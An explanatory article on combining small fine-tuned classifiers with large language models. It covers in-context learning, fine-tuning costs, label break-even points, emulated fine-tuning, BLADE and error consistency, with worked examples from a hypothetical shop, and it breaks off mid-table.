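# Using a small supervised model to check a large language model

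## What is a small supervised model, and why would a large one need it?

A language model is a neural network trained on text. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which training sets in one or more stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses a large body of ordinary text and adjusts the parameters to make the network better at predicting either the next word in a passage or words that have been blanked out. Nobody needs to label the text, since it already contains the right answers. The resulting model has learned grammar, vocabulary and many facts, but has not yet been trained for a specific task.

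Developers can give a trained language model a task in two ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the task, each paired with its correct answer (its label), which changes the model's parameters further. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged. The developer describes the task in the prompt, the text the model receives as input, and may include a few worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calls this method zero-shot when the prompt contains only an instruction and few-shot when it also contains a handful of examples.

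A small supervised model is a model fine-tuned on labeled examples. It has roughly 0.1 to 3 billion parameters and usually does one task, while a large language model has many more parameters and can take on almost any task through its prompt. The boundary is loose, and *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) treats size as relative. A model with 110 million parameters is small beside one with 8 billion, which is itself small beside GPT-4. Most of the small models in the survey have fewer than a billion parameters, and download counts from September 2026 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face show that people still use small models heavily.

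### A classifier and a text generator

Suppose an online shop wants to send each customer message to its delivery, repairs or refunds team. Staff have sorted 20,000 messages by hand over several years. Those messages, labelled with the team staff chose for each, are a labelled dataset that the shop can use to train a classifier.

Many small classifiers follow the pattern of BERT, a Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained by masking 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and having the network recover them from the text on both sides. To turn the pretrained network into a classifier, a developer adds one layer at the end. The network converts the whole message into a list of numbers, and the new layer converts that list into one score $z_k$ for each label $k$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

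$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a message gets scores of 2.0 for delivery, 1.0 for repairs and 0.1 for refunds, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Fine-tuning adjusts the new layer and all the older parameters together to raise the probability of whichever label the staff chose. This takes little computation. Starting from the pretrained model, Devlin and colleagues could reproduce every result in their paper in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips or a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor.

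RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two descendants of BERT, often appear in work on pairing small models with large ones. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT had been trained too little, and they improved the pretraining procedure. *ELECTRA* (2020) changed the pretraining task. A small helper network replaces some of the words in a passage with plausible alternatives, and the main network has to identify which words are original (*Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers*, 2023). Developers then discard the helper and fine-tune the main network for their task. Researchers call these models discriminative because they choose among given labels.

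A generative model, such as GPT-3 or the models behind ChatGPT, writes text. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it, and repeats. If asked to sort a customer's message, it might output the single word "delivery", or a paragraph about couriers from which another program has to extract an answer. Its probabilities cover its whole vocabulary, while the classifier's cover only the shop's three labels.

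The distinction between the two has since become less clear. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a service that restricts a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, to questions with bounded answers. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) gave the service a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals, and it returned only a probability, 0.0. This makes a large model behave outwardly like a classifier, but it does not give the model the shop's 20,000 decisions.

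### The argument in its 2023 setting

The first problem in getting those decisions into a large model was practical, because few of them fit in a prompt. Brown and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, whereas GPT-3's prompt had room for 2,048 tokens, which usually meant 10 to 100 examples.

Three years later, the prompt limit had doubled to 4,096 tokens, but the problem remained. *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a version of GPT-3.5 with this limit, and put 32 examples in the prompt for English tasks and at most 16 for tasks in other languages. Even 16 did not fit for Thai and some other languages, because the model splits those scripts into more tokens. One of the English tasks, judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, has about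 67,000 labelled training examples, so a prompt with 32 examples includes only about one in every 2,000. Accuracy can also vary a lot depending on which examples are chosen and even on their order.

The obvious remedy, fine-tuning the large model, was impractical because the companies that owned the strongest models did not release their weights (another word for the parameters), and few people had the hardware to train models of that size anyway. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed fine-tuning a small model on the entire labeled training set, using local hardware, and running it beside the large one. The small model supplies what they call task-specific knowledge, while the large model handles general language understanding.

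*Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-Context Learners* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2023) followed the same reasoning and added that a small model can reuse data that people have already spent a great deal of money and effort labelling. It also compared using a small model with giving a large model a search engine. A search engine supplies facts that the large model lacks, whereas a fine-tuned classifier supplies a judgement about the case at hand, based on thousands of earlier judgements.

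Some of these conditions were already changing when the papers appeared. One of the two large models that Yang and colleagues used, Llama 2, had public weights, and they fine-tuned it themselves for comparison. Their question-answering tests used a version of ChatGPT with a longer prompt limit. Since then, access to fine-tuning has grown in some places and shrunk in others. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a paid service that lets customers fine-tune models on their own data with a few lines of code. OpenAI, however, is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and existing customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a May 2026 notice to developers quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The weights of some large models are therefore as inaccessible as they were in 2023, while for the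 others, the case for a separate small model has to rest on cost or on the claim that the small model has learned something different.

### Task knowledge and domain knowledge

Yang and colleagues' paper centres on that claim, which they present as an assumption. They write that small models have *task* knowledge from supervised training data, while large models are "endowed with rich *domain* knowledge from large-scale pretraining". If so, the two models are complementary, meaning each gets some cases right that the other gets wrong.

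One example of task knowledge is the shop's convention that damage reported within two days of arrival goes to the delivery team, because the courier pays for it. If a customer writes within that time that a kettle arrived cracked, the message goes to delivery, even though it sounds like a job for repairs. Hundreds of the 20,000 labelled messages reflect this convention, and a small model fine-tuned on them will tend to reproduce it. A large model told only to sort the message has no way to work it out.

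If somebody can state the rule in a sentence, writing it into the prompt is probably the better solution. Labels are more useful when there are many conventions, or when staff apply them consistently but have never written them down.

The large model's domain knowledge helps when the shop starts selling aquarium equipment. Suppose a customer writes, "The impeller just hums and the water isn't moving." None of the old messages mention impellers. The large model's pretraining data very likely included text about pumps, aquariums and complaints about both, so it can identify the problem as a broken pump. The small model may have little to go on beyond "isn't moving", which appears mostly in complaints about parcels in its training data.

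The aquarium message is an example of out-of-distribution data, which is test data that differs in source or kind from the training data. Brown and colleagues had already identified this as a weakness of fine-tuned models, which can rely on features that happen to accompany a label in the training set but are irrelevant to it elsewhere. If most late parcels one year came from a single courier, the courier's name alone may make the model more likely to label a message "delivery". Yang and colleagues designed their experiments around such shifts. For the sentiment task, they fine-tuned the small model on the film-review sentences and then tested it on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. The model still has to decide whether a text is positive or negative, but the subject matter and style change. Under their assumption, a large model should help most in these conditions.

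The division is a simplification. BERT's pretraining covered about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, so a small model also has domain knowledge, though less of it. A large model can also handle some common tasks without labelled examples, such as recognising an angry film review. The contrast is sharpest for tasks like the shop's, which combine local conventions with unfamiliar subject matter, and much weaker for tasks that everybody defines the same way.

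The word "domain" can also cause confusion, because other papers apply it to the opposite model. Yang and colleagues use it to mean familiarity with many kinds of text, which the large model has. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models*, use it to mean specialist knowledge of one field. In their scheme, the small model offers "domain expertise" and the large one contributes general ability, and they list Xu and colleagues' method as an example. Both descriptions can be true of one system, but they are different claims. A small model trained on aquarium manuals would have domain expertise in the survey's sense, but it couldn't identify which of the shop's teams pays for a cracked kettle.

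### Confidence, calibration and scores

Combining two models with different strengths helps only if there is a way to tell which one to follow on a given message. Both 2023 papers use the small model's confidence for this, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer (0.66 for "delivery" in the earlier example). Yang and colleagues want this probability to be high where the small model's task knowledge applies and low where the subject matter is unfamiliar to it. There is then reason to accept the small model's label when its confidence is high and to rely on the large model when it is low.

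This works to the extent that the small model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated classifier reports confidence of about 0.8, around 80% of those answers are correct. A classifier that reports 0.99 on every message and is right on 85% of them is fairly accurate but badly calibrated, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to doubt. Calibration is harder on unfamiliar data. Softmax always produces probabilities that sum to one over the available labels, so the message about the impeller gets three probabilities like any other message, and nothing in the formula ensures that the highest one will be low.

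Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It misleads when one label is rare. Say the shop also wants to flag safety hazards, and 50 of every 1,000 messages report one. A classifier that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are hazards) and recall (the share of real hazards that the classifier flags):

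$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If 50 messages should be flagged and a classifier flags 40, 30 of them correctly, it has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. A classifier that never flags anything has an F1 of zero.

### Three ways to use the small model

The shop can now connect its fine-tuned classifier to a large model in several ways. One is to put the small model's answer into the large model's prompt. The large model then receives the customer's message with a line such as "delivery, confidence 0.66", and gives the final answer. If that answer differs from the small model's, it is called an override. Xu and colleagues' SuperICL and Yang and colleagues' SuperContext both work this way.

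Or the shop can let each model answer without access to the other's answer and use a fixed rule to choose the final label. The rule may average their probabilities or take a vote, which makes the pair an ensemble. The shop can also use the models in sequence, as a cascade. It keeps the small model's label whenever that model's confidence is above, say, 0.9, and sends every other message to the large model. This also saves money if most messages are easy.

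In the remaining use, the small model acts as a verifier, judging whether something the large model wrote is correct, such as a reply telling the customer that she has 60 days to return the pump. The 20,000 sorted messages are no help in training a verifier, because it needs examples that pair a source document with a statement and a label recording whether the document supports the statement. With that training, it can compare "60 days" with the shop's returns policy before the reply goes out.

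## Do small and large models know different things?

If the assumption holds, a small model should learn something from labels that a prompted large model lacks, and it should score higher on tasks where that matters. Average scores can't show that the two models fail on different cases, because the stronger model could also be right on every case the weaker one gets right. They are still the natural place to start, since researchers have measured them on many tasks and with several generations of large models.

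### Fine-tuned classifiers against prompted models

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT), each fine-tuned on four public datasets. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries of 14 types. SST-2 contains sentences and phrases from film reviews, and IMDB contains full film reviews, all labelled positive or negative.

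The small models trained on the whole training set in three runs with different random seeds. The large models received the list of labels and, in a second condition, a few examples of each label. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which gives rare and common classes equal weight.

| Dataset | Training examples | Best small model | Best prompted model | Cost per million requests, small / large |
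|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 120,000 | RoBERTa, 94.63 | Claude, no examples, 91.35 | $10 / $441 |
| SST-2 | 47,144 | BERT, 94.42 | Claude, with examples, 94.41 | $8 / $600 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | RoBERTa, 94.84 | Claude, with examples, 96.48 | $33 / $2,120 |
| DBPedia | 560,000 | BERT, 99.40 | Claude, no examples, 98.83 | $11 / $752 |

On AG News, RoBERTa labeled about 124 more of the 3,800 test articles correctly than Claude did. On DBPedia, both models labeled nearly all entries correctly, but BERT made about half as many errors as Claude (42 against 82 in 7,000 entries). The small and large models tied on SST-2, and Claude did better on IMDB, with about 440 errors in 12,500 reviews to RoBERTa's 645.

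This fits the assumption fairly well. Readers mostly agree on whether a full-length review is favourable, but the topic of a news article depends partly on how someone decides to file it. A story about a software company's profits could go under business or technology. Adding a few examples to the prompt did not convey those decisions to Claude, and its score on AG News fell from 91.35 to 90.56.

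Scores on both sides of the comparison may be inflated. The SST-2 splits add up to 67,349 examples, the size of the public training file, in which many entries are fragments of other entries. A random split of that file would test BERT on some phrases from labelled sentences it had already trained on, so its SST-2 score is probably a little too high. The large models may have seen these old public datasets in pretraining.

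The difference in cost is much bigger than any difference in accuracy, but it includes only the cost of answering requests, not the cost of labeling data. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of annotation for a Walmart survey classifier at about $11,000. At the AG News prices, a firm that paid that much for labels would need about 26 million requests before the small model became cheaper overall.

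### How the number of labels changes the result

Few organisations have 120,000 labelled examples. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) therefore tried to find how many examples a small model needs to match a large one. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on growing subsets of eight datasets, repeated each experiment 100 times, and compared the results with those of prompted models, including GPT-4o mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

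Their first break-even point is the number of labels at which the small model's average score overtakes the large model's. The second allows for luck, since a model fine-tuned on a few dozen examples can do well or badly depending on which examples it gets. It is the point at which

$$\mu_{\text{small}} - \sigma_{\text{small}} > \mu_{\text{large}} + \sigma_{\text{large}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score over repeated runs and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. In the table, the second point is in brackets.

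| Dataset | Classes | Labels needed to beat a prompt with instructions only | Labels needed to beat a prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 30 (50) | 250 (600) |
| SNIPS (request to an assistant) | 7 | 30 (40) | 50 (never) |
| AG News | 4 | 40 (60) | 300 (800) |
| DBPedia | 14 | 40 (40) | 50 (100) |
| SST-2 | 2 | 350 (900) | 9,000 (20,000) |
| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 2 | 350 (500) | 375 (700) |
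| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 2 | 350 (700) | 500 (never) |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no question about a passage) | 2 | 4,250 (6,000) | 5,000 (never) |

Pecher and colleagues find that a small model needs about 100 labels on average to beat a large model given only instructions, but the range matters more than the average. A few dozen labels are enough when there are several categories, while BoolQ takes thousands. This is roughly what one would expect if small models mainly learn from labels where the borders between categories lie. BoolQ has no such borders, so the small model has to get better at reading to answer its questions, which it learns only slowly from labels.

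Pecher and colleagues also found that the large models were much more competitive on datasets they had been trained on. Llama 3 performed about as well as fine-tuned models on SNIPS but much worse on AG News and SST-2. Some of a large model's apparent general ability may therefore come from training on the benchmark.

A small model trained on very few labels has hardly any task knowledge to contribute. In *Koa-decision* (2026), a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 16 examples per class classified 61.35% of SST-2 items correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Valdes Gonzalez's RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 47,144 examples, reached 93.69% on a different set of SST-2 test items.

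### Newer large models

The small model's lead has shrunk or disappeared in several tests against the successors to GPT-4o and Llama 3. Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, tested models on short passages in the style of company filings. Each passage contains one contradiction, which the model must classify as one of 11 types, such as numerical, temporal or policy. EmbeddingGemma, a model with 300 million parameters, got 61.9% right after fine-tuning on 4,158 examples. GPT-5.4, the strongest large model tested, got 61.3% with a definition and one example of every type in its prompt. The other prompted models, all with downloadable weights, scored between 27% and 49%.

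*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5 on requests to automated assistants. On ATIS, a set of questions about flights, RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Haiku scored 84.1%. Part of that gap arose because ATIS uses odd compound labels such as "flight+airfare", and Haiku often produced sensible combinations that were not on the official list. On CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request, the two models scored 89.1% and 88.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

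That tie hides a difference between the models that is the best evidence for complementarity in any of these comparisons. CLINC150 also includes 1,000 test requests that fit none of the 150 kinds, which a good system should recognise as out of scope. RoBERTa scored 96.0% on the ordinary requests, compared with 89.2% for Haiku, but it recognised only 58.1% of the out-of-scope requests, while Haiku recognised 85.6%. Yang and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect this split.

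Rodrigues and Vas then divided the 150 kinds of request into two imaginary apps with 75 each and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the first app only. It scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the second, because its final layer has no output for a label it never trained on. Haiku scored 93.9% when given only the new list of labels.

The small model does worst when labels are scarce and the large model is current. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) used 317 messages to phone companies, labelled by whether the writer intended to leave. Two simple classifiers trained on these messages reached F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.65, while GPT-6.2 Sol reached 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.90. The trained classifiers were much cruder than a fine-tuned BERT, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about small models in general. Weisser and Lukassen also cite a 2026 comparison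 by Rafe and Das in which a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a model derived from BERT, was the most accurate system whenever labelled data were available.

Their prices do weaken the argument from cost. They also tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer, as OpenAI's Decisions API does. One of these, Liquid AI's d1.2-ultra, matched GPT-6.2 Sol's F1 for about $9 per million messages. That is close to Valdes Gonzalez's estimate for running RoBERTa on news articles, although the messages averaged only eight words. The customer also doesn't have to label anything.

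### What RoBERTa learned from 21,000 survey answers

These scores don't show what the small model has learned. Mathur and colleagues come closest to finding out, because they read the cases on which their two models disagreed. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa-based model on 21,000 answers to an open survey question, each labelled with one of 16 topics. It reached an F1 of 96 on about 10,000 further answers. GPT-3.5 scored 79 at first, and 83 after they tried different numbers of examples and ways of grouping the answers in a prompt.

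They then randomly sampled 100 answers that RoBERTa had classified correctly and GPT-3.5 had not, and sorted them by hand into three groups. Their examples paraphrase real answers.

| Kind of error | Share | Example | GPT-3.5's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | 42% | "Info on hours in the assigned dept" | Communicate | Shifts |
| Domain or short text | 35% | "Snack" | No Complaint | Benefits |
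| Compound | 23% | "Train on the equipment" | Equipment | Development |

Walmart files the answer "Snack" under Benefits almost purely by convention. The word alone doesn't show whether the respondent wants snacks, dislikes them or is grateful for them, so even a clever outsider with the list of 16 topics would have to guess. The label for the answer about hours also follows a convention, but a more general one. That answer is about both communication and shifts, and the annotators prefer the more specific topic.

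"Train on the equipment" is different, because the respondent is asking for training and GPT-3.5 seems to have classified the comment by the word "equipment". That is at least partly a reading mistake, and reading is supposed to be the large model's strength. A current model would probably not make this mistake if it were told that Development covered training.

If each group resembles its one published example, perhaps three-quarters of the sample (the granularity and domain groups) reflects conventions. One example per group is weak evidence for that estimate, particularly for the domain group, which combines company usage with answers that are merely short. The sample also contains no answers that GPT-3.5 got right and RoBERTa got wrong. Such answers must exist, since passing RoBERTa's least confident cases to GPT-3.5 raised the combined F1 to 97.5.

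### Could a better prompt supply the conventions?

If task knowledge is mostly convention, an organisation could try writing the conventions down. Mathur and colleagues varied the number and choice of examples in their prompt, which changed the F1 by only a point or two. They did not report trying a rule such as "where two topics fit, choose the more specific", which addresses the largest group of errors.

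Rules of this kind can work very well. In Weisser and Lukassen's data, "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" counts as a departure if the message belongs to Swisscom, but not if it belongs to Salt, which is gaining a customer. They stated this rule in the prompt. On the 81 examples where the right label depends on the company, six of their seven prompted language models were right at least 93% of the time, with no training on the task.

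Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, measured how much such explanations add. Most of the tests used Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe. When the names of the options were vague or invented, a one-line description of each option raised accuracy by 10.7 to 25 points. When the names were already clear, as on CLINC150, descriptions made almost no difference. The less a label's name conveys its meaning, the more a definition helps, so a note that the Walmart label Benefits includes snacks might help a lot.

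Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that definitions can miss a lot. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, a prompt that defined all 11 types of contradiction with an example of each, and the model got only 33% right. Fine-tuning it on the 4,158 labelled passages raised this to 61.5%.

Retrieval is one way around the problem. For each new message, a program finds the most similar messages in the labelled collection and adds them to the prompt. These may well include an earlier message containing the word "snack". Bodner found that this raised Jev's accuracy by 6 to 11 points when the collection had the same number of examples for each label. The gain fell to between 0 and 3 points with more realistic collections, such as when the examples came from an earlier year than the messages. Some other decision models gained nothing, and one lost 14.5 points.

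The labels contain the task knowledge, and a large model can use a good part of it through written rules and retrieved examples, so training a small model is now only one of several ways to use a large set of labels. Fine-tuning still has the advantage that nobody needs to know in advance which labeling conventions matter.

### Conventions or shortcuts?

The small model may instead score well because it has learned shortcuts, like the name of the shop's unreliable courier, that go along with a label in one dataset but have nothing to do with the task. Researchers usually set aside a random part of the same data as their test set, so it contains the same shortcuts. A model that relies on them gets a high score that it would not repeat on other data.

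Conventions and shortcuts are hard to tell apart in such a test because both are patterns in the labels that an outsider couldn't guess. But staff intend to keep applying a convention. The rule about cracked kettles will still hold next year, whereas a shortcut based on the courier may stop working if the courier improves or loses the contract.

Some of the results above could depend heavily on shortcuts. On ATIS, a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words got 95.2% right, almost as many as RoBERTa, and both beat Haiku by more than 11 points. Very little of RoBERTa's advantage over Haiku can therefore depend on a deeper understanding of the request. Perhaps questions about flights use a different vocabulary from questions about fares, in which case counting words is a legitimate method. But a dataset full of shortcuts would also produce this sort of result.

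The messages about Swisscom and Salt are closer to a proper test, because the words stay the same while the correct label changes. On these, Weisser and Lukassen's trained classifiers were right 51% and 60% of the time, which is close to guessing. They had evidently learned that words like "switch" indicate a departure, but not who was leaving whom. A classifier can therefore learn a shortcut from labels instead of the task. This result may not extend to a fine-tuned BERT with more data, since one of these classifiers ignores nearly all word order and both had only about 250 training examples.

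Kumar and colleagues checked for one particular shortcut. Their dataset contains several altered versions of each original passage, so a model might recognise a passage from training without having learned anything about contradictions. They repeated the experiment with all versions of a passage on the same side of the split, and accuracy was 63.0%, slightly higher than before. Memorised passages were therefore not the explanation. Another possibility remains, which is that language models wrote the passages and inserted the errors, with no human annotation at any stage. The fine-tuned model may have picked up habits of those generators that real company filings lack. (GPT-5.4 may have benefited too, since a related model was among the generators.)

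The general remedy is to test on data from another source, which is why Yang and colleagues tested their film-review sentiment model on reviews from Amazon and Flipkart. A model that relies on real knowledge of the task should lose less accuracy on the new data than one that relies on accidental patterns in its training data. But if the new source has its own conventions, even a model that has learned the old ones perfectly will lose accuracy.

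### Varying pretraining and fine-tuning separately

All these comparisons change two things at once, because the small model has fewer parameters and less pretraining but also has labels that the large model lacks. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) found a way to vary the scale of pretraining and the scale of fine-tuning independently.

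Their method, emulated fine-tuning, compares a small model before and after fine-tuning and applies the difference to a large model that has had only pretraining. If $x$ is the text so far and $y$ a possible next token, the combined probability is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

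The fraction is above 1 for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely and below 1 for tokens it made less likely. A program rescales the results to sum to 1, picks a token, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Invented numbers make the arithmetic visible:

| Next token | Large, pretrained only | Small, pretrained only | Small, fine-tuned | Fraction | Combined |
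|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.79 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.11 |

The large model can identify the right city but is more likely to answer with the year. The small model has learned from fine-tuning that the answer should be a place, but it can't determine whether that place is Paris or Beijing. Together they produce "Paris", which neither model would reliably have produced alone.

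The experiments used three model families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon), with small versions of 7 billion parameters and large ones of up to 180 billion. Mitchell and colleagues generated answers to 512 prompts, half from everyday conversations with a chatbot and half from a forum where people explain difficult subjects simply. GPT-4 then rated the answers for factual accuracy and helpfulness. Combining large-scale pretraining with small-scale fine-tuning closed nearly 70% of the accuracy gap between the small and large fine-tuned models. The reverse combination, small-scale pretraining with large-scale fine-tuning, mainly improved helpfulness.

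This is the most direct support for the idea that facts come mostly from pretraining and the manner of responding from fine-tuning. But the setup is quite different from the shop's classifier. The fine-tuning taught general conversation rather than the labels of one task, and the "small" models were at least 20 times larger than most small supervised models. GPT-4's ratings are also imperfect. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error, although a careful check of 30 disagreements mostly favoured GPT-4.

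Fine-tuning at a larger scale produced more helpful answers, which is also evidence against a simple version of the argument. It suggests that large models learn more from fine-tuning than small ones do. Small models would then be an inexpensive way to store task knowledge, but not especially good at learning it.

For classification, Kumar and colleagues ran something like a controlled version of the same experiment. When they left EmbeddingGemma's pretrained parameters fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, accuracy was 27.1%. When they fine-tuned the whole model on the same labels, it rose to 61.9%. More pretraining did not make up for leaving the parameters fixed, since an embedding model with 8 billion fixed parameters reached only 23.3%. Pretraining on the right subject did not make up for it either. FinBERT, a BERT model with further pretraining on financial text, scored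 27.6% with its parameters fixed and 59.3% after fine-tuning, about the same as the general-purpose model in both conditions. On this task, familiarity with finance and knowledge of the 11 categories seem to be separate.

### When the small model is the specialist

Yang and colleagues give the large model the domain knowledge. *BLADE* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reverses the roles. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters supplies specialist knowledge of law or medicine, and a general large model contributes language comprehension and reasoning. The small model writes a paragraph of background relevant to an exam question, and the large model reads it and chooses the answer.

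Li and colleagues trained the small model in three steps. First, they continued its pretraining on legal or medical text. Second, they fine-tuned it to produce passages like those ChatGPT wrote when given exam questions with the correct answers and asked for the knowledge needed to reach them. They kept only the passages that enabled ChatGPT to answer correctly. Third, they searched for a short sequence of artificial input tokens that made the small model's output as useful as possible to the large one.

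On JEC-QA, a set of Chinese legal exam questions, this raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 19.4% to 25.5%. The scores are low partly because a question can have several correct options, and an answer counts only if it includes exactly those. Searching the same legal texts and giving ChatGPT the best match raised its accuracy to 23.8% at most. The gains were larger on Chinese medical licensing questions, where ChatGPT went from 36.5% to 56.4% on the section about traditional medicine. On CaseHOLD, an English legal dataset, ChatGPT improved only from 62.6% to 64.8%, which was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's pretraining already included some of the relevant English law.

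That contrast fits a simple explanation: the small model helps to the extent that it was trained on material the large one wasn't. A 2023 version of ChatGPT probably had patchy coverage of Chinese law, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model could fill some of the gaps. Models released since then were trained on far more text, so they probably have fewer such gaps in published law and medicine. Their training data is still unlikely to include an organisation's private documents.

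Pretraining the small model on legal text was not enough to make it useful. With ChatGLM2-6B as the large model, accuracy on JEC-QA was 25.3% without the small model. Adding the small model before any special training lowered accuracy to 23.9%. Adding it after the legal pretraining gave 24.9%, still below the large model alone. The small model helped only after it was also fine-tuned on the filtered passages, which raised accuracy to 26.2%, and the final step raised it to 28.0%. Li and colleagues added the steps in order, so it's unclear how well the fine-tuning would have worked without the legal pretraining. But even here, where the small model's role is to supply legal knowledge, it had to learn from solved questions which parts of the law were worth mentioning.

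BLADE is compatible with Yang and colleagues' method because neither relies on a fixed link between a model's size and the type of knowledge it has. What a model knows depends on its training data. In the 2023 experiments, the small model was trained on the labels and the large model on a broad range of text, mainly because that was the affordable arrangement. A small model trained on the right legal texts can supply subject knowledge, and a large model trained on the labels can learn the conventions.

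The claim that a small supervised model knows something different from a large model therefore holds only if the small model's labels contain information that the large model has not received in some other way. This is plausible for the Walmart survey and the shop's cracked kettles, but much less so for film reviews. If the large model gets the same labels, most of the difference can disappear. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on the labelled passages raised its score from 48.7% to 62.9%, one point above an encoder about a ninetieth of its size.

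## How much can a second model add in principle?

To find out whether two models fail on different cases, someone has to run both on the same labelled cases and sort the results into four groups. Suppose the shop does this with 1,000 messages:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 720 | 130 |
| Small model wrong | 80 | 70 |

Of 1,000 messages, the small model gets 850 right and the large model 800. At least one of them is right on 930, so someone who always picked the correct answer when either model offered it would score 93%, the perfect-choice ceiling. This ceiling is 13 points above the large model's score. It is 8 points above the small model's, because the large model gets 80 messages right that the small model gets wrong.

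With the same two scores, the ceiling could range from 85% to 100%. It would be 85% if the large model were right only on messages the small one also got right, and 100% if the large model were right on all 150 messages the small one got wrong.

The ceiling applies only to methods that pick one of the two answers. A large model that is given the small model's prediction can output a third label, so it may occasionally be right on one of the 70 messages that both models got wrong on their own.

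### Error consistency

Accurate models agree a lot even when their errors have nothing to do with each other. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they have the same outcome on 82%. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is 50%. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare the mistakes of people and image classifiers, corrects for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give it as

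$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which the models are both right or both wrong, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share one would expect if they were unrelated. The shop's models have the same outcome on 79% of messages. Chance alone would give 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20, or 71%, so $k$ is 0.08 / 0.29, about 0.28.

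A $k$ of 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. A $k$ of 0 means they are right or wrong together as often as unrelated models would be, and a negative $k$ means this happens less often than that. Some messages, such as those that contain two complaints, are hard for almost any model, so $k$ is usually positive.

Goel and colleagues criticise the measure for counting two different wrong answers as agreement. This doesn't affect the ceiling, since choosing between two wrong answers can't help, but it matters in practice. If the models give different wrong answers, such as "repairs" and "refunds", staff can see that the message needs checking, but if both wrongly answer "repairs", nothing draws attention to it.

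### Overlap on four sets of questions

*Collaborative Enhancement of Large and Small Models for Question Answering* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the overlap between a fine-tuned small model and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 on four sets of multiple-choice questions. ReClor has logical reasoning questions from American graduate admission exams, MedMCQA has medical questions, LogiQA has logic questions from Chinese civil-service exams, and CSQA has common-sense questions. The last three columns below can be calculated from the first three.

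| Dataset | Only small right (%) | Only large right (%) | Both right (%) | Neither right (%) | Ceiling (%) | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 25.4 | 32.6 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 88.0 | −0.19 |
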